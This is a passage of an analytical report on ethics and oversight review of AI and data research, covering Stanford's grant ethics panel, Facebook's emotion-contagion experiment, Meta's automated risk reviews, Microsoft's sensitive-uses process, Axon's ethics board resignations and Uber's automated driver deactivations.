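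The letter does describe one case in which the review led researchers to a serious danger that they had apparently missed, as its founders had hoped it would. A team wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. While working through the examples in the instructions, the researchers realised that someone could use the algorithm to find poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for help. In response, the organisers developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

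The review is now an established part of HAI's grants. Stanford HAI's *2024 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria, and HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires the review. The Stanford Daily reports that researchers outside the grant programme have asked the panel for advice and that the organisers have begun expanding into other areas of engineering.

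The organisers would like the NSF to do something similar. NSF applicants already have to describe how their work could benefit society, and the organisers suggest asking about possible harms too. They think adding one or two reviewers to the NSF's existing panels may take less time than setting up a separate process. But this would be weaker than Stanford's scheme unless those reviewers could ask applicants for changes.

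### Workload, copied answers and broken promises

Magnus calls scale the biggest challenge, since reviewing 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 4,000. With two readers each, 4,000 proposals would require professors to do at least 8,000 readings. The founders propose having staff or junior researchers do a first sort, which they estimate would halve the number of proposals professors have to read. The burden on applicants seems tolerable so far. None of those interviewed wanted a shorter statement, though nearly all said they would not have time for a much heavier process.

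More worryingly, researchers may learn to write what the panel wants to read. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, warn that compulsory statements can be shallow, turn ethics into box-ticking and give people a false sense of security. They describe an earlier trial in which a British funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their work. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. The applicants later said they had lacked guidance and felt out of their depth. Those who did better had brought in specialists from other fields.

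Stanford's panel provides such specialists, and it can send back an empty statement. In response to requests for more guidance, the founders added a list of common risks with model answers. The toxicity team shows how useful such guidance can be, but the list also makes copying easy. One model answer is a promise to advocate for privacy in papers and talks, much like the promise that got the stress-sensing project approved. An applicant with a similar project can now offer this from the start without having thought about employers.

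It is also unclear what happens if a researcher breaks a promise after receiving the money. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that prior approval has become a hurdle for some researchers to clear and forget. Like Ferretti and colleagues, they want committees to review projects again afterwards. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly objects to making reflection a one-time exercise that rests on whoever submits the proposal. In 2021 the founders planned to have researchers report on their ethics statement in their annual grant report. This would take little extra work, because researchers have to write the report anyway, but the organisers don't mention any such check in their 2024 letter.

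The panel is also made up of Stanford staff, so the people a project might harm have no say in the review, which the founders call an obvious limitation. No pupil or schoolteacher had to agree that the AI tutors were safe. The Reddit moderators spotted problems that a university committee could not fix, and a few teachers might have pressed the tutoring team harder on its vaguest answer.

Researchers who dislike the review can also apply for money elsewhere, as members of the Data Ethics Club pointed out. The founders rely on this to answer the charge that they threaten academic freedom. They can't fully satisfy both sets of critics, because the more funders adopt such a review, the harder it is to avoid and the more power its panels have over what people may study. The funding condition also only affects research that needs a grant, and the Reddit experiment probably did not cost much.

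## Facebook's emotion experiment and the company review that followed

A company that studies its own users doesn't need a research grant, so a condition like Stanford's doesn't apply, and American law rarely requires the company to consult an ethics committee. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw on its site to find out whether emotions spread between friends online. It published the results in 2014 and, after an outcry, set up its own ethics review.

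### A week of missing posts

People on Facebook write far more than their friends can read, so a ranking algorithm chooses which posts appear in each user's News Feed. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University describe how their experiment altered this selection. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. It then hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the kind being hidden had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. Hidden posts stayed on friends' own pages and could appear in the feed later, and the experiment did not affect private messages.

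Losing posts of any kind might change how people write, so each experimental group needed a control group that lost a matching share of its feed at random. The two groups needed separate controls because positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in only 22.4%. Removing 10% of the positive posts therefore removed about 4.7% of a person's feed, while removing 10% of the negative posts removed about 2.2%.

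The researchers then calculated the percentages of positive and negative words in people's own posts. The table gives the differences from the control group in percentage points.

| Posts hidden from the feed | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

These effects are tiny. About 620,000 of the users posted something that week, and they wrote 122 million words, or roughly 200 each. A drop of 0.1 percentage points is one fewer positive word per thousand, so hiding happy posts reduced the average user's output by about a fifth of a positive word. It more noticeably reduced how much people wrote overall, by 3.3%. The paper argues that small effects still matter on a site this large, and estimates that even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

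It is less clear that anyone's mood changed. The software only counted words, so it could count "not happy" as positive, and people with gloomy feeds may have held back cheerful posts out of tact. But a small average effect doesn't prove that the experiment was harmless, because the effect on a few people could have been larger. The only selection criterion the paper mentions is using Facebook in English. A sample of this size almost certainly included people with depression, and the paper describes no attempt to identify or protect them.

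### Why no committee reviewed it

Critics objected that users had consented only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. The paper reporting the experiment claimed that users gave informed consent by accepting the company's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. This is a very loose use of the term, since users did not know about the experiment and could not refuse to take part.

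The Common Rule did not cover Facebook's privately funded experiment. Cornell had its own ethics committee, but the committee decided that it had nothing to review. The university first explained that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had access only to results, "and not to any data at any time", in a statement quoted in TagTeam's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*. In a later version, which appears in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Facebook Offers Apology Following News Feed Study Involving Cornell Professor* (2014), the university said only that he had no access to "individual, identifiable data".

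Whether this is a good reason depends on what the Cornell researchers did before there were any results. The university said their work was limited to initial discussions, analysing the results and helping to write the paper. But the paper lists all three authors as having designed the research. If the Cornell researchers helped decide whose posts to hide and how many, they helped plan an intervention on people, even if only Kramer carried it out.

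The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), seems to have received another account. According to Retraction Watch, Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, said that the authors' letter claimed Cornell's approval for work on a "pre-existing dataset". The data existed because of the experiment, though such approval would have been ordinary if the researchers had merely found the data. When a university reviews only the analysis and the law doesn't cover the company, the part that affects people can go unreviewed without anyone breaking a rule.

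PNAS requires its authors to follow the Common Rule even when the law does not. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, conceded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook had no obligation to comply with the rule and that the rule did not prevent the study's authors from using Facebook's data. The editors did not retract the paper and still thought publishing it had been appropriate, but they were concerned that Facebook's data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

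An ethics committee might well have approved the experiment. If it judged the risk minimal, it could have waived consent, since telling people that their feed would show fewer happy posts would have spoiled the result. But the committee would probably have asked Facebook to tell them afterwards. One commentator in *Special Report*, an article on the controversy, recommends this when researchers cannot ask for consent first. The committee might also have asked about teenagers and people with depression.

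### The process Facebook published in 2016

Facebook apologised in October 2014 and announced new guidelines. According to the text quoted in HuffPost's *Social Media Research Ethics Clarity Needed*, a panel from the company's research, engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would review any work with academics, as well as studies of particular groups or of deeply personal matters "such as emotions".

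In *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer liked the company's promise to keep publishing research, but thought it impossible to judge the panel without knowing who was on it and how it worked. She asked whether the lawyers and policy staff had any training in research ethics, and whether a scientist could appeal if they rejected a study arbitrarily. She pointed out that ethics committees sometimes approve studies they should reject and reject studies they should approve, and she feared that companies were copying a system that already worked badly in universities.

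Facebook answered some of these questions in June 2016. *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) gives a short account of the company's review process, and Jackman and her colleague Lauri Kanerva published a longer one in a law journal. All new employees learn the company's rules on privacy and data access. Those who do research also attend a course on the review process, and the reviewers take the US National Institutes of Health's human-subjects training.

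Before starting any study, an employee must propose it to a research lead, a manager with expertise in the field and training in research ethics. Most proposals are ordinary product tests, such as whether a button works better in a different colour, and the lead can approve these quickly. If a study concerns a particular group, such as people of a certain age, or a topic that people may consider deeply personal, the lead must send it to a group of five. The lead can also send any other study, and Jackman writes that the company prefers to refer too many rather than too few.

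The group's five members are employees with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. They weigh a study's possible benefits to Facebook's users or to general knowledge against risks such as harm to vulnerable people or privacy problems that the company's separate privacy review has not addressed. They also ask whether users would expect the company to use their data this way, according to Consumerist's *Facebook Now Has An Internal Panel Reviewing Research On You* (2016). They can consult experts from inside or outside the company. A study may begin only when the full group agrees that the benefits are clear and that the researchers have addressed the risks. In principle, this is stricter than a university board, which decides by majority vote.

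The research lead matters more than the five-person group, however, because the group normally sees only what the lead passes on. That decision can depend heavily on how a study is described. If the emotion experiment's designers had proposed it in 2016 as a study of whether sadness is contagious, it would clearly have gone to the group. But the paper also describes it as one of Facebook's many tests of the ranking algorithm, meant to find out whether emotional posts are more engaging. A busy lead could in good faith have approved that version as a product test.

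### "Beyond IRBs" and the trouble with insiders

Facebook staff had already presented the process at a workshop in Washington in December 2015. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data privacy, had invited 65 academics, officials and company representatives to discuss how to review research that the Common Rule doesn't cover. Its *Beyond IRBs* (2017) contains the proceedings. In the keynote, the law professor Ryan Calo asked whether company reviews should be voluntary, whether they needed an outsider, and how they would differ from ordinary self-regulation. Two years earlier, he had proposed that companies set up small "Consumer Subject Review Boards" with varied expertise and fixed principles.

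The participants agreed more about the problem than about the solution, and one summed up the day by saying that "no one has it figured out." Some of a university board's independence comes from tenured professors, and companies have no equivalent. Companies also worry that outside members would learn their trade secrets. One discussion group concluded that a company's board should consist of insiders and should review any use of data that either goes beyond regular product improvement or may affect people's lives. The second condition would cover much that Facebook's process lets a manager approve as a product test.

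The forum's checklist for company boards is a reasonable standard for judging Facebook's. It includes whether a board has members with outside viewpoints, whether at least one member does not answer to senior management, and whether the board records the reasons for its decisions. All five members of Facebook's board worked for the company. An employee who blocks a project that senior managers want may have to explain the decision to the people who decide on promotions. Outsiders took part only by invitation. The Benton Institute reported that Facebook declined to name the five members.

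Facebook also did not publish the group's decisions, so nobody outside the company could tell what share of studies its five members rejected. Outsiders can criticise Stanford's panel for recommending every proposal in its first year because its founders published the figures. Jackman told the workshop that Facebook intended to be more open about the process, especially with users, and the 2016 publications did go further than most companies had. Jules Polonetsky, the forum's chief executive, called the longer article "a valuable model" in Future of Privacy Forum's *Examining Ethics, Privacy, and Research Reviews*. The article is a model of procedure, though, and readers can't tell from it whether the reviewers use good judgement.

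In *Untangling research and practice*, danah boyd makes the more basic criticism that the debate about consent and company ethics boards missed what had upset people, which was Facebook's everyday practice as much as the study. The ranking algorithm decides every day whose sad news a user sees. If it hid cheerful posts because this kept people on the site longer, the effect on them would be the same as in the experiment, but there would be no study to review. She wants the same approach to ethics for research and ordinary business. The principle is hard to dispute, but a board that had to approve every change to the feed would soon approve them without proper review.

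### The case for testing on some users first

Meyer has defended company experiments more forcefully than most. She and other academics wrote in *Nature* that the "vitriolic criticism" of the emotion study could have a chilling effect on valuable research, IU McKinney School of Law reported. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) attributes much of this criticism to a mistake, the "A/B illusion". In an A/B test, a company gives some users version A and others version B, and compares the results. People often object to such a test even though they would not have objected if the company had given everyone A, or everyone B, without testing either.

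Suppose Facebook is considering a new way of ranking posts that would seriously distress one user in 10,000, though nobody knows this yet. Introducing it to a billion people would harm 100,000 of them. Testing it on a million first would harm 100 and give the company a chance to notice before the rest are affected. Facebook asks for nobody's consent in either case, but the test looks worse, mainly because it is called an experiment and has a control group.

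This argument is strong for changes that a company would otherwise make anyway. It also supports the emotion experiment, because some researchers had suspected that seeing other people's happiness on social media makes users miserable. If so, the ordinary feed was already hurting people, and Facebook had a good reason to find out. The results suggested the opposite. The argument does not support the Zurich Reddit experiment, because without the study nobody would have posted on the forum as invented trauma counsellors. It also doesn't explain why Facebook could not have told its users afterwards.

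The test also protects people only if the company measures the harm. A company that compares only the time users spend on the site may well choose the version that distresses them. Reviewers could help without forbidding the test by asking which harms the company will measure and at what point it will stop the test.

Meyer was most alarmed by Facebook's suggestion, in its 2014 announcement, that it might turn to methods other than experiments. Experiments are the best way to find out what causes what, and she would rather companies run ethical ones than give them up. Strict review could discourage experiments. If a test needs approval and an untested launch does not, a manager in a hurry has a reason to skip the test.

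### From human reviewers to an "instant decision"

Product launches at Facebook needed approval through a process separate from research review. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, reviews new products and features for privacy and safety risks, whether or not they involve research. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has supervised the company since a 2012 agreement on users' data, and current and former employees say this is why privacy reviews became compulsory. News reports since 2025 have covered product review but not what has become of the five-person research group.

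In May 2025, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that, according to internal documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the old system, they write, human assessors had to approve a feature before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new one, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team confirms that it has met these requirements, then launches the feature. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, for instance when the risks are new or the team asks for a review.

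Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, then told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that NPR had mischaracterised the plan. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. By his account, people write the rules in advance, for example on when a product must delete data. The system then applies them and sends a person any case that it flags or that the rules don't cover.

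The two accounts differ less than they appear to. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said the system would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. Some decisions about products for teenagers are low-risk, such as the colour of a button, but they have to be identified as low-risk before anyone has examined them, and a system that relies on a questionnaire has only the product team's answers to go on. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have no incentive to make privacy a priority. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

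Automation is also more consistent than a person working through a stack of routine forms, because software applies a deletion rule to the ten-thousandth product the same way as to the first. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, thinks a company that wants both speed and quality has to use more AI and have people check it.

How much the audits help depends on when they happen and how many cases they cover. Suppose Meta carries out 30,000 reviews a year, and the software settles 27,000 of them and wrongly clears 2%, or 540 features. If auditors re-examine a random 5% and recognise every mistake, they will find about 27. The catch rate (the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct) is then only 5%, and the other 513 features stay in use. The 27 mistakes should still show Meta roughly how often the system fails, and if several have the same cause, Meta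 can fix the rule for later products.

Meta has since reduced the number of people who could do such checking. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff that the company needed fewer roles because it had moved from individual manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process.

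By March 2026 the company had stopped playing down the role of AI. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, says that the company does tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts double-check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems. Manual processes are to be "the fallback — not the default". The AI now also scans product proposals and checks for problems while engineers write the code. This improves on relying on the questionnaire, because a team can forget to mention a risk that is visible in its code.

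It is unclear whether experts check every result before launch or only a sample afterward. If they check every result, there is a human in the loop, though possibly one with very little time per case. If they check only a sample, most features reach the public without review by anyone outside the product team. The phrase "instant decision" fits sampling better. Protti gives no figures for how often the experts disagree with the AI or how many reviews are completed without a person. Users in the European Union may be treated differently because, under the 2025 documents, decisions about their data and products remained with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

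Meta also enforces some rules in its software. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies privacy requirements when a program tries to access data. Such a control should work even if a team has filled in its questionnaire badly. But it can only enforce rules about data, and the emotion experiment would probably have passed its checks, because software sorted the posts, the researchers never saw their text, and the risk came from what users stopped seeing.

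## Review boards at Microsoft, Axon and other companies

Meta now uses software to decide most of its product reviews. Microsoft sorts its generative AI products by risk with a short questionnaire, but specialists still review the uses most likely to harm people, and the company has turned down business as a result. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a board of outsiders that could only advise, and most of its members resigned in 2022 over a plan for armed drones. At some banks and health organisations, an internal board must approve every algorithm.

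### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft set up its research ethics programme in 2013, a year before Facebook published its emotion experiment. According to Microsoft, the programme advises, trains and reviews teams that do academic research with people or their data, and since 2017 it has supported an institutional review board registered with the US government. *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) describes how the company built a submission system for web researchers, using a survey of 358 papers and a test with 14 users. The founders of Stanford's review praise the programme in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) for taking a wider view than most boards. However, the programme's stated purpose is the fairly traditional one of protecting research participants.

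Microsoft has a separate review for "sensitive uses" of its AI products. According to *Governing AI*, its May 2023 policy paper, staff must report any system whose foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. This would include software that decides which patients get care first and cameras that might discourage people from joining a protest. Because it includes misuse, the review covers much more than an American ethics committee does.

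A reported case goes to the Sensitive Uses team in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The team reads the project's impact assessment and questions the people building the system. It sends novel or especially serious cases to a panel of Microsoft experts in fields such as engineering, law and human rights. The panel advises the team, which then sets requirements that the project must meet to go ahead. According to Microsoft's training course *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, senior leadership makes the final decision on novel, high-impact cases.

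In the best-known refusal, Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on its body and dashboard cameras, because it thought this premature. The training course describes what may be the same case. A law enforcement agency wanted to identify drivers at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The reviewers rejected the first use because a mistake on the street could lead to a wrongful arrest. They allowed a trial of the two prison uses, on condition that people kept control of the system and that the customer trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before extending it. Judging each use separately was more useful than giving a single verdict on face recognition, because the same software can do very different harm in different places.

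Most of the reviews Microsoft has described ended with conditions on the product. For a service that makes near-perfect copies of a person's voice, Microsoft restricted who could buy access and added checks that the speaker had consented. Another product drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the draft cannot enter a patient's record until the radiologist has reviewed and approved it. In this case the ethics review led to a human check, which can still fail because a radiologist who uses the tool to save time has a reason to read the draft quickly.

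The approval step in Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, has a larger gap. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says that users must approve every action that sends or changes something, unless their original instructions already gave permission. A user who tells the agent to write and send emails to all their clients may therefore not see the emails before they go out.

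The 2026 report puts the total since 2019 at over 1,900 cases, more than 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of the latest cases involved agents or similar autonomous software, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. The team handled about 13 cases a month in the programme's first four years and now receives about 38. Unless the team has grown at the same rate, each case gets less attention than it used to.

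Microsoft does not say in its account of these reviews how many projects it refused or changed, so the total of 1,900 shows only that staff use the process. The process also depends on someone reporting the case, and sellers may have to report a deal they want to close. Microsoft trains them to recognise sensitive uses, and written criteria at least make it harder to claim afterwards that nobody knew. Facebook's research leads had a similar power to decide what the reviewers saw.

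### Axon's outside board

Axon's AI Ethics Board advised the company on the ethical implications of its products. The board's members came from artificial intelligence, computer science, privacy, law enforcement, civil liberties and public policy (Henriquez, 2022, *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans*). One member, Ryan Calo, had earlier proposed review boards for companies that experiment on consumers.

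For several years Axon often followed its ethics board's advice. In 2019 it announced that it would not put face recognition on its body cameras, and it also dropped a tool for collecting social media data after the board objected, according to Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*. Police forces might well have bought face recognition, so this was a real concession. Axon rejected other advice, and the members knew when they joined that it could.

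The board then spent more than a year on Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use the weapon only where it might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. According to Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, which summarises a later report by the members who resigned, the majority accepted that the drone might save lives, but worried that police would misuse it, as some had misused Tasers on children and people under restraint. They also feared that officers would use force more often.

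Suppose a police force uses the drone 50 times in a year. If it replaces a gun five times, it may save several lives. But if officers would otherwise have waited or kept talking in the other 45 cases, the force has also shocked 45 people unnecessarily. A literature review that the board commissioned found mixed evidence on whether Tasers increase the use of force, so nobody could say how many unnecessary shocks to expect.

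The board also drew up safeguards in case Axon went ahead anyway. The drone should never fire autonomously, officers should have to try to calm the situation first, and police would need permission from legislators. Axon was willing to adopt meaningful safeguards, but the majority still voted no because some police agencies do not enforce their own rules or punish officers who break them. The four who disagreed had a reasonable case, since a small pilot is one of the few ways to find out whether officers would use the drone instead of guns or in situations they could have resolved with patience.

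On 2 June, about a week after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan. It would station Taser drones in schools and other likely targets, with AI-powered cameras to help direct them. Fortune (2022) reported that the chief executive, Rick Smith, had promoted drones in schools since at least 2019. He compared them to fire sprinklers. But The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that the board had never considered using the drones against mass shootings. The board had also warned Axon for years about constant real-time surveillance.

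Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. They wrote in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had "pleaded with the company to pull back" and that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Smith argued in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that the idea needed to be part of the public conversation about school safety. That would be a better reason to publish an essay about drones than to announce that the company will develop them.

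Axon halted the project as the members left. The resignations probably contributed, but the digital rights group EFF had also put pressure on the company by urging people to challenge Smith in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit. Axon continued to promote armed drones and later bought a maker of military drones.

An advisory board can therefore have considerable influence while management wants its advice, but much less once management has made up its mind. Axon's board could not stop the announcement, but its members could tell the public what they knew, and people listened because nine of them had resigned. They could resign only once, and doing so ended their early access to Axon's plans, which was one of the things they had valued most about the board. Axon could have protected the board's role without giving it a veto by agreeing not to announce any new weapon until the board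 had published its advice. The public would then have been able to read the objections before Smith went ahead.

### Boards that approve algorithms

In *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) looked for boards with more formal power. In 2023 they interviewed 17 people who build, use, study or evaluate AI: eight from industry and three each from universities, government and nonprofits. They chose practitioners over executives, who might know the official policy but not how it works.

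Eight of the 17 worked with an algorithm review board, a committee that oversees how an organisation develops and uses algorithms. Four of the boards were in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government. Five boards, all in health or finance, could decide whether an algorithm went ahead. The technology and government boards could only advise.

The finance boards review every model but examine risky ones more closely. One interviewee said a low-risk model may get approval almost instantly and a complex one within a month. In health, approval can take more than a year if the software works with electronic patient records, because the board checks it several times. Elsewhere, a board may read only the documentation, or see a system only when its developers ask for a review.

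When Hadley and colleagues asked what made such governance succeed, ten people mentioned fitting it into existing procedures. Banks, for example, could add AI to the work of officers who already checked whether their financial models were sound. Six mentioned support from leaders, which brings staff and money. The most common obstacle, named by 13, was the conflict with profit. Several said that companies see review as a cost because it slows down development, and some feared that reviewers could lose their jobs in a downturn.

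These are opinions about what works, from a small, non-random sample. Hardly any interviewees could say how they would know whether a board was effective. Some boards counted reviews or registered tools, and one took the absence of public failures as success, although an ineffective board could also avoid them by luck. A company could learn more by occasionally submitting a model with a known flaw, without telling the reviewers, and recording how often they find it.

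None of the interviewees thought an ordinary ethics committee was enough, partly because it isn't designed to monitor software that stays in use for years.

### Why engineers dismiss ethics workshops

A board with a veto can stop a bad design, but it depends on engineers to describe the design honestly and think of a better one. Google tried to influence engineers before review. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) analyse more than 70 workshops that they and their colleagues ran at Google between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. Over a day or two, a team read a story about its technology's future, played the parts of people the technology might affect, and agreed on specific changes or investigations.

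The analysis identifies 23 ways in which such workshops fail, most of them because engineers don't find the exercise credible, relevant or usable. Some facilitators discussed fairness without connecting it to any design decision. Others lost credibility by suggesting a machine-learning technique that the field had abandoned years before. Senior engineers dominated the discussion while junior ones deferred to them, and friendly teams sometimes agreed so quickly that they examined nothing. Participants also said that the problem was for the lawyers or policy staff to handle. Teams close to a launch, when the workshop might have mattered most, tended to postpone it.

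After a workshop, a team's commitments tended to come up again in later discussions if the team had written them into its own goals or product requirements. Workshops that ended in general conversation usually had little visible effect.

Lange and colleagues call their list a set of hypotheses, which seems right because they did not formally measure whether any product became safer, and facilitators had an interest in the programme's success. Teams also volunteered, so the study can't show how engineers would react if they had to attend. But it suggests that compulsory review can backfire, since some of the most hostile participants had been through an earlier ethics review whose recommendations were impossible to apply. A board that gives vague or impractical advice may make engineers less willing to cooperate with the next board.

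### Independence and the power to stop a project

Workshops can't replace a board, because the teams that most need a workshop can decline it. The three kinds of board differ mainly in who sits on them and what they can do.

| | Microsoft's sensitive-uses review | Axon's ethics board | Algorithm review boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Employees | Outsiders | Apparently mostly employees |
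| Power to stop a project | Sets binding requirements; senior leaders decide the hardest cases | None | Five of eight boards |
| Access to information | Detailed, once someone reports a case | Detailed on the pilot, but Axon bypassed the board on the school plan | Half of the boards review everything |
| Publication | Totals and selected cases | Members informed the public and published their reasons after resigning | Policies mostly internal, except in government |

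The people who could stop a project mostly worked for the organisation that wanted it, while the independent board could not stop one. This is understandable, since few companies would let outsiders veto a product. But the formal power to veto is therefore little evidence of how often reviewers use it against a profitable project, and neither Microsoft's totals nor the eight boards' own measures show how often they do.

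A company could combine the two arrangements. Insiders would review every high-risk product and could block it, while a few outsiders would see every case and could publish their disagreements without resigning. The outsiders would need to see approved cases as well as refused ones, because the worst mistakes are likely to be among the approvals. Trade secrets are an obstacle, but one that can be overcome, since Axon showed its board an unreleased weapon for more than a year. Microsoft could start much more simply by publishing how many of its 450 cases it refused.

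## Uber's automated driver deactivations and the European law on human decisions

Microsoft and Axon set up their review boards voluntarily and decided how much power to give them. By contrast, European data protection law usually requires companies to involve a human when software makes a decision with serious consequences for a person. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking this rule. Uber's software had blocked drivers' accounts without anyone examining their cases. In a separate lawsuit, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled in 2023 on drivers whose cases Uber said its employees had examined.

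### How drivers lost their accounts

Uber's software monitored how people drove and how passengers rated them, and it automatically suspended a driver's account if it detected possible fraud. Sterling writes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete. The Dutch regulator found that low ratings could also lead to a temporary suspension, or to a permanent one if the ratings stayed low. Ravia and Hammer (2026) write in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* that the practice lasted from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber has since stopped it.

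If a driver makes a long detour because the police have closed a bridge, the trip data look the same as those of a driver who is inflating the fare. The driver could easily explain the detour, but nobody asks before the suspension, and the driver earns nothing through Uber until it ends. Uber says such suspensions were usually brief, but even two days matter to someone who pays weekly rent on a car.

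In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the investigation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier fines in the same proceedings: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the European Union.

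### The reviewers in Krakow

Four other drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber denied that software had made these decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company argued that a program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. But Uber's own privacy notice gave the deactivation of fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making, which did not help its defence.

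The district court accepted Uber's account of human review, but the appeal court overturned this on 4 April 2023, according to a note by Fountain Court Chambers. It held that, for three of the four drivers, Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The reviewers worked remotely in Krakow, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted these three drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the decisions, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account.

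The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account. The court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough.

The judgment means that Uber, which had the records, could not show that the Krakow team was doing more than rubber-stamping. It does not prove that the team was rubber-stamping, and a company with careful reviewers but no notes could lose in the same way. This still seems fair, because a driver in London cannot find out what happened in an office in Poland. Uber could have strengthened its case by recording what the reviewers looked at, how long they took and how often they rejected the software's flags.

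An interview is useful but incomplete evidence of human oversight. It would let the driver at the closed bridge explain what happened, which a review of the trip data would not. But the explanation can't affect the decision unless the interviewer can overrule the software.

The court also ordered Uber to explain the decisions, including which factors counted and roughly how much. Uber argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court found it disproportionate to withhold everything. Six months later, a judge found that Uber had still not complied in two drivers' cases. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release by the drivers' union ADCU, the company had supplied more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling. At €4,000 a day, the €584,000 penalty covers 146 days.

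An Amsterdam court had gone further in April 2021, ordering Uber to reinstate a group of British drivers within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But Uber had not defended the case, so the order is poor evidence of what Uber's reviewers did.

### The fine and Uber's reply

The regulator's case was simpler than the drivers' lawsuit because the regulator found what the CNIL's summary calls a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

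| Decision | Human involvement | Basis of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | None, according to the regulator | The suspension followed automatically from the software's suspicion |
| Temporary or permanent deactivation for low ratings | None, according to the regulator; Uber denies automating permanent deactivations | The deactivation followed automatically from the ratings |
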